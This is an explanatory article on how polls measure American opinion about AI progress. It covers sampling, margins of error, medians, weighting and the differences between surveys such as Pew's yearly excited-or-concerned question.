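# Measuring Public Opinion on AI Progress

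## What an opinion poll about AI is and who runs them

An opinion poll estimates what a large group of people think by asking a small part of it the same questions. Pollsters have asked Americans about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2015, rarely at first, but almost every month by 2026. They ask whether people are excited or worried about AI, what they think it will do to jobs, whether the government should restrain it and how often they use it. Companies, campaigners and journalists quote the answers, often from memory.

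In May 2026 the news site Axios opened its article *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) by saying that if AI were a candidate for office, it "would be losing in a landslide". Two surveys from the months before had conflicting results. In Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 66% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years and 34% expected a net negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked adult citizens in February and March about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive impact while 42% expected a negative one.

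Part of the explanation is in a footnote. Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans on how companies ought to behave, had excluded from "the public" everyone who did not use AI or care about it, roughly 28% of the original group. If all of those people had answered "net negative", the positive share among all adults would have been about 48%; if all had answered "net positive", about 76%. But the exclusion cannot explain the whole difference, because Just Capital surveyed the full adult population in autumn 2025 and still got 58% positive. The two polls also seem to have offered different answer choices. Just Capital's two figures add up to 100, so everyone it counted picked a side, while 41% of Annenberg's respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. Even among the Annenberg respondents who did pick a side, only 29% were positive. The polls also used different time horizons,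 and Just Capital asked its question as part of a survey about corporate conduct. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences mattered.

### What a pollster does

A poll starts with a population, the group whose opinion the pollster wants to know. The pollster then draws a sample, the people who answer, either by random selection (of postal addresses or telephone numbers, for example) or from volunteers who signed up to take surveys online. Everyone in the sample gets the same question. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew varied the order of the first two options and kept "equally" last, so that the order would not favour either side.

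Samples never match the population exactly. Older people may answer more readily than younger ones. Pollsters adjust for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample resembles the population on known traits such as age and education. CBS News (2026), for example, reported weighting a May survey of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race and education.

The results then go into a topline, a document with the exact wording of each question and the overall percentages. Pew's June topline shows that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, 37% were equally both and 1% gave no answer. Toplines are worth checking because a summary can leave out the largest group. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said the harm and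 good were equal. A summary that gave only the ratio of the first two groups, more than four to one, would omit that 52%.

Finally, there is the margin of error. A different random draw would have produced slightly different people and slightly different percentages, and the margin measures how far that luck alone could move a result. For a proportion *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is

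$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true one. The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. If a pollster drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. With 1,000 respondents it is

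$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} = 1.96 \times 0.0158 \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. A result of 50% therefore fits a true figure anywhere from about 47% to 53%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

Careful pollsters publish something wider than this. For a 2026 telephone poll of about 1,000 adults, Gallup (2026) reported 4 points instead of 3.1. The usual reason for such a difference is weighting: when some answers count for more than others, the result leans on fewer people. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gives a formula that takes this into account. It estimates the variance, the square of the standard error, as

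$$\hat{V}(\hat{p}) = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}\cdot\sum_i \left[w_i\,(y_i-\hat{p})\right]^2$$

where $w_i$ is respondent *i*'s weight, $y_i$ is 1 if that person gave the answer in question and 0 if not, and $\hat{p}$ is the weighted percentage written as a proportion. With equal weights this shrinks to $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(n-1)$, which is the simple formula again give or take one respondent. A few very large weights push it up quickly, because the formula squares them.

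The margin of error is also much larger for subgroups, where many of the more quotable findings about AI come from. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 people in June and July. Before any allowance for weighting, the margin was 2.7 points for the full sample, 6.7 points for the 213 people aged 18 to 29, and 7.8 points for the 157 independents.

Sampling error explains little of the difference between the two surveys. It might account for about three points on each side, but the positive shares were 49 points apart. The formula covers only the error that comes from drawing a random sample, so a poll with a narrow margin can still be badly wrong about public opinion if its respondents don't represent the public or its question is poor.

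### Who asks, and why

The organisation that collects the answers often did not choose the questions. YouGov, a commercial polling company, has interviewed Americans about AI for CBS News, *The Economist* and the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution. The polling company's name is a clue to how the sample was recruited, but readers also need the sponsor's name to understand why the poll was commissioned and how the sponsor hoped to use the results.

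Non-partisan institutes have the least at stake in any particular result. Besides Pew and Annenberg, they include AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Gallup, which is a company but takes no side in politics. They tend to publish exact wording, sample sizes and dates. Their omissions are mostly due to timing and space. Pew asks its excited-or-concerned question only about once a year, a long gap in this field, and notes in its topline that it is holding back other questions from the same survey. Reports on the institutes' work leave out more. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) leads with the 64% who gave AP-NORC that answer, and many readers will remember only that percentage.

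Universities and newsrooms run polls to attract attention as well as to learn what people think. The headline of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that Americans' use of AI is rising while their views of it "sour", but the university also releases the full questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) leads with the finding that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. Headlines usually leave out how strongly people feel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) drew on a question with graded answers. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) points out that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", so most people on either side held a milder view.

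Academic teams have more room to ask questions that wouldn't make a lead news story. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked 5,154 adults to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. About 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, yet the average score was 48%, no better than guessing if those were the only two answers allowed. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

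Commercial companies such as YouGov and Ipsos make their living from panels, which are standing pools of people who answer surveys regularly. They publish some polls to advertise the business, and much of the rest belongs to clients. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and her colleagues note in the main review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), that some research is behind paywalls and that companies and political pollsters generally keep their findings private. AI companies do the same. They have good reason to find out what customers and voters think of them but no duty to publish the results, so the polls they do release are a selection.

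Campaign groups also choose which polls to publish. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts kept up to date until January 2024, warns that whether several sponsors release a survey "may depend on its results". If a group ran five identical polls of 1,000 people and published only the most favourable, the published figure would overstate support for its cause by less than two percentage points on average. Choosing among differently worded questions can distort the results far more. In April 2023, according to AI Impacts, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some AI development among people who had just read a message in favour. Less than two weeks later, the think tank Rethink Priorities showed people arguments on both sides and found 51% support for a pause on AI research. The proposals were not identical, but the 18-point gap is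 much too large to be due to chance.

Sponsors also interpret their results, and slant can be easier to spot in the interpretation than in the numbers. Two sponsors, for example, describe better-informed people as agreeing with them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, credits the best-informed people in its survey with "a healthy skepticism". Just Capital, writing for executives, says the public fears mass layoffs, which "the more informed audiences have reframed as skill transformation".

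### From scattered questions to monthly tracking

Before 2018 there were only scattered surveys, including a Morning Consult poll and a postal survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, both in 2017. The first long academic survey, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, came out in 2019. Regular tracking began in November 2021, when Pew first asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, a question it has repeated every year since. Polls became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the 45 American surveys that AI Impacts had counted by January 2024, only about ten date from before 2023.

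The GovAI review gives a better idea of the field's size. It draws on AI SHARE, a database that researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere built from English-language survey questions about AI. The first version holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and 189 of those studies are surveys of the public. Sampling was often weak. Dreksler and colleagues report that, among 112 studies, 43% recruited people online without trying to make them resemble the population, 39% made some attempt, and 18% used probability samples, in which nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. These figures mainly reflect academic work, which supplies 92% of the 189 surveys. The polls that make the news are a different mix, and most of them came after the database ends.

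In a later article, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) complained that the United States had no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI. Pew's yearly question is long-running but not comprehensive. Epoch AI (2026) has since started a monthly tracker with Ipsos that will repeat the same core questions, but it covers how people use AI more than what they think of it.

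### Six things called "opinion on AI"

A poll can also mislead when readers take an answer about one thing as an answer about another. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) reported that 70% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society. Two months later, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. These results are compatible because expected effects and policy preferences are separate quantities, and a person can expect AI to do good and still want it developed more slowly. At least six such quantities are called opinion on AI. The table gives one result for each, with trust and use taken from a February poll by YouGov (2026). The table's row on forecasts refers to artificial general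 intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Quantity | One result |
|---|---|
| Feelings | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, June 2026) |
| Expected effects | 42% expect a negative impact on the country, 17% a positive one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) |
| Forecasts of capability | 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence within five years (AI Policy Institute poll of July 2023, listed by AI Impacts) |
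| Policy preferences | 72% support pausing or slowing development (Just Capital, August 2026) |
| Trust | 58% trust AI not much or not at all (YouGov, February 2026) |
| Use | 63% have used AI, 23% use it regularly (YouGov, February 2026) |

Most questions in the AI SHARE surveys (88%) concern what people know or believe about AI, while few concern what they do (7%) or feel (4%), according to Dreksler and colleagues.

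People who argue about AI often confuse one row with another. In StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a transcript of a podcast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that American voters in polls are "in a total panic" about AI, but that their revealed preferences (what they actually do) show "they're all using AI". He is right that the two differ and that behaviour is evidence. But "all" is an exaggeration, since fewer than a quarter of adults use AI regularly. Using a tool is also a poor guide to what someone wants done about it, just as people who drive to work every day can still want lower speed limits. In Just Capital's August survey, 78% of the most frequent AI users supported a pause, compared with 72% of the public as a whole.

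## What "the median American" can mean

Writers often summarize polls on AI by describing a typical person. The newsletter article *Americans Hate AI*, for example, claims that "the average American despises AI", partly because 50% of the adults in a Pew survey were more concerned than excited about it. Other writers use "the median American" or "most Americans". These phrases refer to different calculations, which can give different answers from the same poll results.

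If respondents were lined up in order of their answers to one question, the median respondent would be the person in the middle, and the median would be that person's answer. To find it in a published table, a reader adds up the percentages from either end until the total passes half. The answer where that happens is the median. In a weighted poll, halfway means half the total weight. This method works for any answers that have an order, such as "very bad" to "very good", even if the distances between them are unknown. Calculating a mean requires giving each answer a number, and so deciding, for instance, that "very bad" is exactly twice as bad as "somewhat bad". The mode is the most common answer, and finding it doesn't require the answers to have an order. A majority is an answer, or a group of answers, that more than half of the people gave, and many questions don't produce one.

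These measures differ on a question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 adult citizens from its opt-in panel what effects AI would have on society.

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 8% | 8% |
| Somewhat positive | 24% | 32% |
| Neither positive nor negative | 16% | 48% |
| Somewhat negative | 25% | 73% |
| Very negative | 20% | 93% |
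| Not sure | 6% | |

Among the 93% of respondents who expressed a view, the median answer is "neither positive nor negative", though only 16% of all respondents chose it. The most common answer was "somewhat negative". On a scale from 2 ("very positive") to −2 ("very negative"), the mean is about −0.3, which is slightly negative. Neither side has a majority, since even the two negative answers together make up only 48% of people with a view. It would therefore be correct to report either that the median American is neutral about AI or that the most common view is negative.

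YouGov also asked about effects on people's own lives. Positive answers (34%) slightly outnumbered negative ones (31%), the reverse of the earlier question, but the median was again "neither".

### Pew's yearly question

Pew's question about excitement and concern has only three answers, so its median is easy to follow. These results are from Pew Research Center's June 2026 topline. The earlier toplines (Pew Research Center, 2022; Pew Research Center, *Survey question wording and topline*, 2023; Pew Research Center, 2025) give the same figures for the years they cover.

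| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | under 1% | Equally |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 1% | Equally |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 2% | More concerned |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1% | More concerned |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | More concerned |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% | More concerned |

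"More concerned" is at the end of the scale, so it can be the median answer only if more than half of the people answering choose it. In December 2022 it had 38%, and the running total passed half only with the "equally" group. By the following summer it had 52%, and the median respondent had moved from "equally" to "more concerned". A rise of 14 points is far too large to be sampling error. (The 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first year is slightly less comparable with the rest.)

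The median misses a good deal of change in opinion. The share of excited people halved between 2021 and 2026, but if everyone who left that group had moved to "equally", the median response would not have changed. Subtracting the concerned share from the excited share gives a figure that changes with every such shift. It fell from −19 in 2021 to −23 in 2022 and −42 in 2023, and has stayed between −40 and −43 since. On this measure too, most of the change came between 2022 and 2023.

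Since 2023 the median has depended on a share very close to 50%. In June 2026 the share was 52% with a margin of error of 1.8 points, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 50.2% to 53.8%, so sampling error was almost enough to reverse the result. In 2024 and 2025 sampling error could have reversed it. The margin was 1.6 points in both years, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and the 2025 topline, which gives ranges of 49.4% to 52.6% and 48.4% to 51.6%. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023) gives a margin of 1.4 points for the much larger 2023 survey of 11,201 respondents, but even that range starts at 50.6%.

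Four results in a row at 50% or above are better evidence than any one of them. Their average is 51.25%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points if the four samples were independent. But Pew draws them all from one standing panel, and some members have probably answered in several years, so the real margin is wider. "About half of adults are more concerned than excited" is a safer claim than "the median American is more concerned than excited", even though the second has been true of every sample since 2023.

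### People without an answer

It is true of the 2025 sample only because of the people who skipped the question. They have no place in the line, so finding the median means leaving them out, and that raises every other share. If a fraction *d* of the sample gave no answer, a share *p* becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-d}$$

In 2025 the three answers add up to 98%, so 51% of the people who answered were "more concerned". Pew rounds its figures, but even with the least favourable rounding (49.5% against 38.5% and 10.5%), the share would be just over half. Leaving out people who didn't answer also raises the 2026 figure from 52% to 53%.

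Pew's question has few non-answers partly because it doesn't offer "not sure". When Pew does offer it, many people choose it. In the 2025 survey, Pew asked half of the sample what role AI should play in selecting who serves on a jury. 5% said a big role, 28% a small role, 47% no role at all, and 19% were not sure. "No role at all" falls short of a majority of all respondents, but it is clearly the median among those with a view, 59% of whom chose it. If the unsure were pressed to answer and all of them wanted AI to have some role, the median would become "a small role". But only about one in seven of them would need to choose "no role at all" to keep the median there, so it is fairly safe. YouGov's median of "neither positive nor negative" is less safe, because it would become "somewhat negative" if all of the 6% who weren't sure leaned that way.

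Leaving out unsure respondents can also hide a change. Pew has asked whether AI will ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. From 2024 to 2025, "no" fell from 63% to 54% and "not sure" rose from 23% to 33%, while "yes" stayed at 13%. The fall in "no" therefore came with more uncertainty, not more trust. Among people who answered yes or no, "no" went from 83% to 81%, so a table without the unsure would show almost no change.

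### Does "equally" belong in the middle?

Finding a median in Pew's series also assumes that "equally concerned and excited" falls between the other two answers, although Pew always lists it last. Placing it in the middle is easiest to defend if the question measures excitement minus concern, because the three answers then represent positive, zero and negative values.

The balance between concern and excitement doesn't show how strong either feeling is. If people rated each feeling from 0 to 10, someone who gave both a 9 would be torn and someone who gave both a 1 would be indifferent, but they would give Pew the same answer. The torn person would also be far more concerned than someone who rated concern 3 and excitement 2, yet Pew would count only the second person as "more concerned."

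In the shift of 2023, a person whose concern and excitement both started at 6 could have joined the "more concerned" group because concern rose to 8 or because excitement fell to 4. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) heads its chart of the series "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time". That may well be right, but falling excitement alone would produce the same figures.

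*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 2,002 British adults about the two feelings separately. Of these adults, 77.3% agreed they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% agreed they felt worried about the potential risks. Those figures add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% must have agreed with both statements, and at most 22.7% can have agreed with neither. This suggests that a middle group like Pew's contains more people who are torn than indifferent, though people who agreed with both statements may not feel both equally, and British views of chatbots may differ from American views of AI.

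In its 2025 survey, Pew also asked people to rate AI's risks and its benefits for society separately, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Excluding people who were unsure, the median rating was "high" for the risks and "medium" for the benefits. This is better evidence that the middle of the public leans towards worry, which is clearly milder than despising AI.

### How uncertain a median is

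Some surveys ask for a number instead of a category. Enock and Margetts also gave their respondents an unmarked slider from 0 (chatbots will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The median was 60 and the mean was 56.7. The mean is lower because the answers below 60 were, in total, further from 60 than the answers above it. If someone at 20 had dragged the slider down to 0, the mean would have dropped slightly but the median would not have changed.

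A median also has a sampling error, but statisticians measure it in ranks, meaning positions in the list of answers sorted from lowest to highest. Half of the population is below the true median (ignoring ties), so each randomly chosen respondent has an even chance of falling below it. Penn State's course page *For A Median* works this out for five respondents. The true median is between their lowest and highest answers unless all five fall on the same side of it. The chance of that is 2 × (½)⁵, or one in 16, so the range from lowest to highest has about a 94% chance of containing the true median.

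With more respondents the range can be much narrower than that. Among *n* people, the number who fall below the true median is *n*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root of *n*. The 95% limits are therefore the answers at ranks

$$\frac{n}{2} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2} = \frac{n}{2} \pm 0.98\sqrt{n}$$

For a sample of 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 469th answer to the 531st, with answers ranked from lowest to highest. *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* (Bland, 2015) gives the general formula, which works for any percentile. For the median, dividing the ranks by *n* gives ½ ± 0.98/√*n*, where 0.98/√*n* is the ordinary margin of error for a share of 50%. So if a pollster publishes a margin of 3.1 points, the median's interval runs from roughly the 47th percentile of the answers to the 53rd. If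 the published margin allows for weighting, this interval does too.

The method requires no assumption about how the answers are distributed. Ialongo (2018), in *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles*, tested it on simulated samples of 20 to 120 values. Even with very lopsided data, it gave satisfactory ranges for the median, while a method that assumes a bell curve gave unreliable ones. The method does lose some precision. In Bland's example, the lung capacity of 57 medical students, the range for the median is 3.75 to 4.30 litres and the range for the mean is 3.9 to 4.2.

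The width of the range on the scale depends on how many people answered near the middle. For example, if 1,000 people each give a number from 0 to 100, and 465 answer 20 or less, 465 answer 70 or more and the other 70 are spread evenly between, the median is about 45. But the range runs from about 23 (the 469th answer) to about 67 (the 531st), so the median is almost useless as a summary. If 200 people instead answer exactly 50 and fill ranks 401 to 600, both limits are 50 and the range has no width.

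This happens in real surveys with short rating scales. *Futile therapeutic nursing interventions in adult intensive care* reports a median rating of 4 for each of two clinical situations, with a range of 4 to 4. The mean rating for one of them had a range of 3.42 to 3.62. A zero-width range shows only that many people gave the same answer, and opinion on either side could change a good deal before the median moved.

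For the British slider, the limits are the answers at about ranks 957 and 1,045 of 2,002, which anyone can look up in the data Enock and Margetts have released. The sample is a bigger problem, because the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people volunteer for studies, and about 68% of them used chatbots at least weekly. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which the figure for the British public was 35%. Regular users scored about 19 points higher on the slider than other people of similar age, sex, education and politics. A rough correction that reduces weekly users to 35% of the sample would lower the mean by about six points, to roughly 50, and would probably lower the median too.

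### Nobody has to be in the middle of everything

Even a perfectly measured median would describe the answers to only one question. Suppose three people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will AI benefit society? | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| How worried are you that AI will take your job? | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| How strictly should the government regulate AI? | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

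Ben is in the middle on benefits, Ana on jobs and Cal on regulation. A writer who combined the three medians would describe a "median American" with moderate views on everything, but no such person exists here, because each of the three is at an extreme on the other two questions. The same person would be in the middle every time if people fell in the same order on all three questions, for example if those who expected less benefit also worried more about their jobs and wanted stricter rules, but real opinions follow that pattern only loosely.

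The median American's answer also depends on which use of AI the question is about. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults how they would feel if AI programs could do six things, on a five-point scale from "very excited" to "very concerned". The median answer was "somewhat excited" for household chores, "equal excitement and concern" for diagnosing medical problems and "very concerned" for making important life decisions.

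The median answer within an age group can also differ from the national one. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, as were 51% of those aged 30 to 49 and 59% of those 65 and over. Among people aged 50 to 64 the share was 47%, so that group's median answer was "equally". A year earlier, the median was "equally" in the two youngest groups and "more concerned" among people aged 50 to 64. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the margins of error for age groups are wide.

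Two views can each have majority support even if most people don't hold both. In the June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expected it to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Those percentages alone don't show that the typical American holds both views, because the share of adults who do could be anywhere from 23% to 52%.

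## Choosing whom to ask: random samples, sign-up panels and weighting

Pollsters calculate margins of error as if they had chosen respondents at random, but few polls come close to doing so. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because most surveys now run online, where people who use AI are easier to find than people who don't.

### Random addresses

Pew asks its questions about AI on the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who answer surveys on many subjects. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for June 2026, recruitment starts from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew draws addresses at random and sends each one a letter with an upfront reward. It asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, so that the keenest person in the household doesn't volunteer instead. Pew has recruited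 this way since 2018, and before that it dialled random telephone numbers.

For each survey, Pew then draws a sample from the panel. In June 2026 it picked 4,069 members, offered them between $5 and $20, and got answers from 3,488. Of these, 126 answered by telephone, which brings in people who can't or won't take surveys online. In February, 189 of 5,119 respondents answered by telephone (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). Telephone respondents are few, but a survey about AI needs them. If 5% of adults never went online, and so never used a chatbot, leaving them out would raise the measured share of chatbot users from a true 49% to almost 52%.

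The 3,488 people were 86% of the members Pew had picked. Most of the losses had come earlier. Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those whom Pew then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026. The cumulative response rate multiplies the stages:

$$0.12 \times 0.74 \times 0.40 \times 0.86 \approx 0.03$$

So about 3 in every 100 people whom Pew tried to recruit ended up in the survey.

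### Random telephone numbers

Instead of using a panel, the Quinnipiac University Poll has interviewers call landline and mobile numbers that a computer generates at random, and ask the questions in English or Spanish. Unlisted numbers are as likely to come up as listed ones (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Its March 2026 poll on AI reached 1,397 adults this way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* calls this method the long-standing gold standard of polling.

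The method has advantages for a question about technology, because it needs no internet connection and every poll starts with new people who haven't spent years answering surveys. But hardly anyone picks up. Peter Enns and Joey Marshall, who work for the survey company Verasight, put the response rate of telephone surveys in the 1990s at 36%. Their 2026 paper, *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, gives a range of 1.6% to 3.4% for today's most rigorous random samples, whether by telephone or from a panel.

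### Opt-in panels, quotas and social media

An opt-in panel is made up of people who volunteer to take surveys. According to Gallup, panels usually recruit them through online adverts, membership lists of professional bodies, and customer lists such as an airline's loyalty scheme. Other members look for paid surveys and sign themselves up. The largest panels have millions of members.

To get a sample that looks like the country, the company sets quotas. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, a study for Pew, aimed for 5,000 interviews in each of three opt-in samples. They reserved 38.6% of the places in each, or about 1,930, for people with no more than a high school education, because that was that group's share of the adult population. The quota guarantees the right number from this group, but they are the first 1,930 to answer and not a random selection.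 OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, also warns that many companies treat their selection method as a trade secret and don't discuss it even with the client.

The wording of an invitation can also skew a sample. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a study that first recruited Americans from the website Prolific to match the country on age, sex and ethnicity. The advert was titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", and the people who responded knew generative AI unusually well. The paper attributes this partly to the advert's title and partly to Prolific's members, who tend to know more about technology than the public does. Pew's panel members joined to answer surveys on many subjects, so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in AI.

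Polls on social media have no defined population, so their results describe only the people who voted. Suppose someone with 100,000 followers asks on X whether AI will do more good than harm, and 20,000 people vote. Some are followers, some saw the post because the site recommended it, and some came through a link that a friend shared to swing the result. They may live in any country. The person who posted the question can't tell how many people saw it and ignored it, and can't weight the answers without knowing the voters' ages or education.

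### How weighting works

In the simplest form of weighting, post-stratification, the pollster sorts respondents into groups whose true size is known from a census or a large government survey. Everyone in group *h* then gets the weight

$$w_h = \frac{N_h/N}{n_h/n}$$

where $N_h/N$ is the group's share of the population and $n_h/n$ is its share of the sample. A group that makes up 40% of the population and 20% of the sample gets a weight of 2. The corrected estimate is the average of the groups' results, with each group counted at its true size:

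$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

The population shares in the next table are the education targets that Mercer and Lau used. The sample of 1,000 people and their answers are invented.

| Education | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Expect more good than harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 38.6% | 25% | 1.54 | 20% |
| Some college | 30.0% | 30% | 1.00 | 25% |
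| Bachelor's degree or more | 31.4% | 45% | 0.70 | 35% |

Without weighting, 28.3% of the sample expect more good than harm. Weighting lowers the figure to 26.2% because the sample has too many graduates, who are its most hopeful group.

Real polls weight on many traits at once. Pew's include age, gender, education, race, religion, party, volunteering, how often people use the internet, and whether and how they voted in 2024. Sorting 3,488 people by every combination of these would leave most groups empty. Pollsters therefore often use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the traits match. YouGov pointed out a weakness of this method in 2016. Samples tend to have too few minorities and too few people with little education, and the shortage is worst for people who are both. If a pollster rakes on race and education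 separately, the minority respondents can still be more educated than minorities in the population. Pew avoids this by matching some traits in pairs, including race with education.

Weighting also costs precision. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) expresses what is left as a number of people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

This effective sample size equals the real one when all weights are the same and falls as they spread out. For the 1,000 people in the table, it is about 897. The loss can be much larger in practice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, which means the variance was 1.68 times that of a simple random sample. The effective sample size was therefore about 790, and the margin of error was about 3.5 points instead of 2.7. Pew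 limits the loss by trimming the most extreme weights.

### What weighting can't repair

Precision is a fair price if weighting removes the bias, but it removes only some of it. Suppose that 49% of adults use AI chatbots, which is the share that Pew found in February 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Suppose also that 40% of users and 15% of non-users expect AI to do more good than harm. The true figure for all adults is

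$$0.49 \times 40\% + 0.51 \times 15\% \approx 27\%$$

An online panel in which 70% of members use chatbots would report

$$0.70 \times 40\% + 0.30 \times 15\% \approx 33\%$$

even if everyone answered honestly. The error is the difference in the share of users multiplied by the difference in opinion, or 0.21 × 0.25, which is 5.25 points. If users and non-users agreed with each other, the surplus of users would do no harm.

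The pollster can see that the panel is too young and weights it by age. Here is one way the numbers might look.

| | Share of adults | Share of panel | Chatbot users among adults | Chatbot users in panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 40% | 38% | 61% |

After weighting, each age group counts for half, and the share of users in the panel falls from 70% to 68.5%. If age affects opinion only through chatbot use, the estimate falls from 32.5% to 32.1%. Nearly all of the error remains, because the people who joined the panel use chatbots more than other people *of their own age*. Weighting on education as well would correct for a surplus of graduates, but the graduates in the panel would still use chatbots more than most graduates do.

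*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports on an Italian survey that circulated through social media, mailing lists and messaging apps and collected 1,906 usable responses. Weighting barely changed the share of chatbot users in the sample, which was 80.4% before and 80.1% after.

Weighting on chatbot use itself would correct the estimate only if the panel's non-users think like non-users elsewhere. In the example, they do, so giving users a weight of 0.7 and non-users a weight of 1.7 would produce the true figure of 27%. But non-users who fill in online surveys for money may well be more at ease with technology than other non-users. If 20% of the panel's non-users were hopeful instead of 15%, the weighted estimate would be about 30%. Enns and Marshall give a case where weighting makes the estimate worse. People with little education who agree to take a political survey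 are often more interested in politics than those who refuse, so giving them extra weight exaggerates the public's interest in politics.

The pollster would also need a trustworthy figure for chatbot use, which has to come from a good probability sample. Such figures go out of date quickly, since Pew's was only about a third in 2024.

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested how much bias weighting removes, using more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016. Pew compared the results with 24 figures from government surveys. The average bias was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method brought it below 6. The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political traits such as party and voter registration to the basic demographic ones reduced the bias by another 1.4 points, while more complicated methods never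 improved on plain raking by more than 0.3.

### How much estimates of AI use vary

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares answers to the same questions about AI from two samples of American adults, surveyed in November and December 2024. One had 1,510 people from Prolific, and the other had 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other companies. On Prolific, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, against 29% in the other sample. These percentages are now two years old, but because the wording was identical, the 35-point gap is hard to explain except by differences in who took part. Both samples came from sign-up panels, but the second matched the census on education and income as well as on age, sex, race and region, while Prolific's had fewer quotas.

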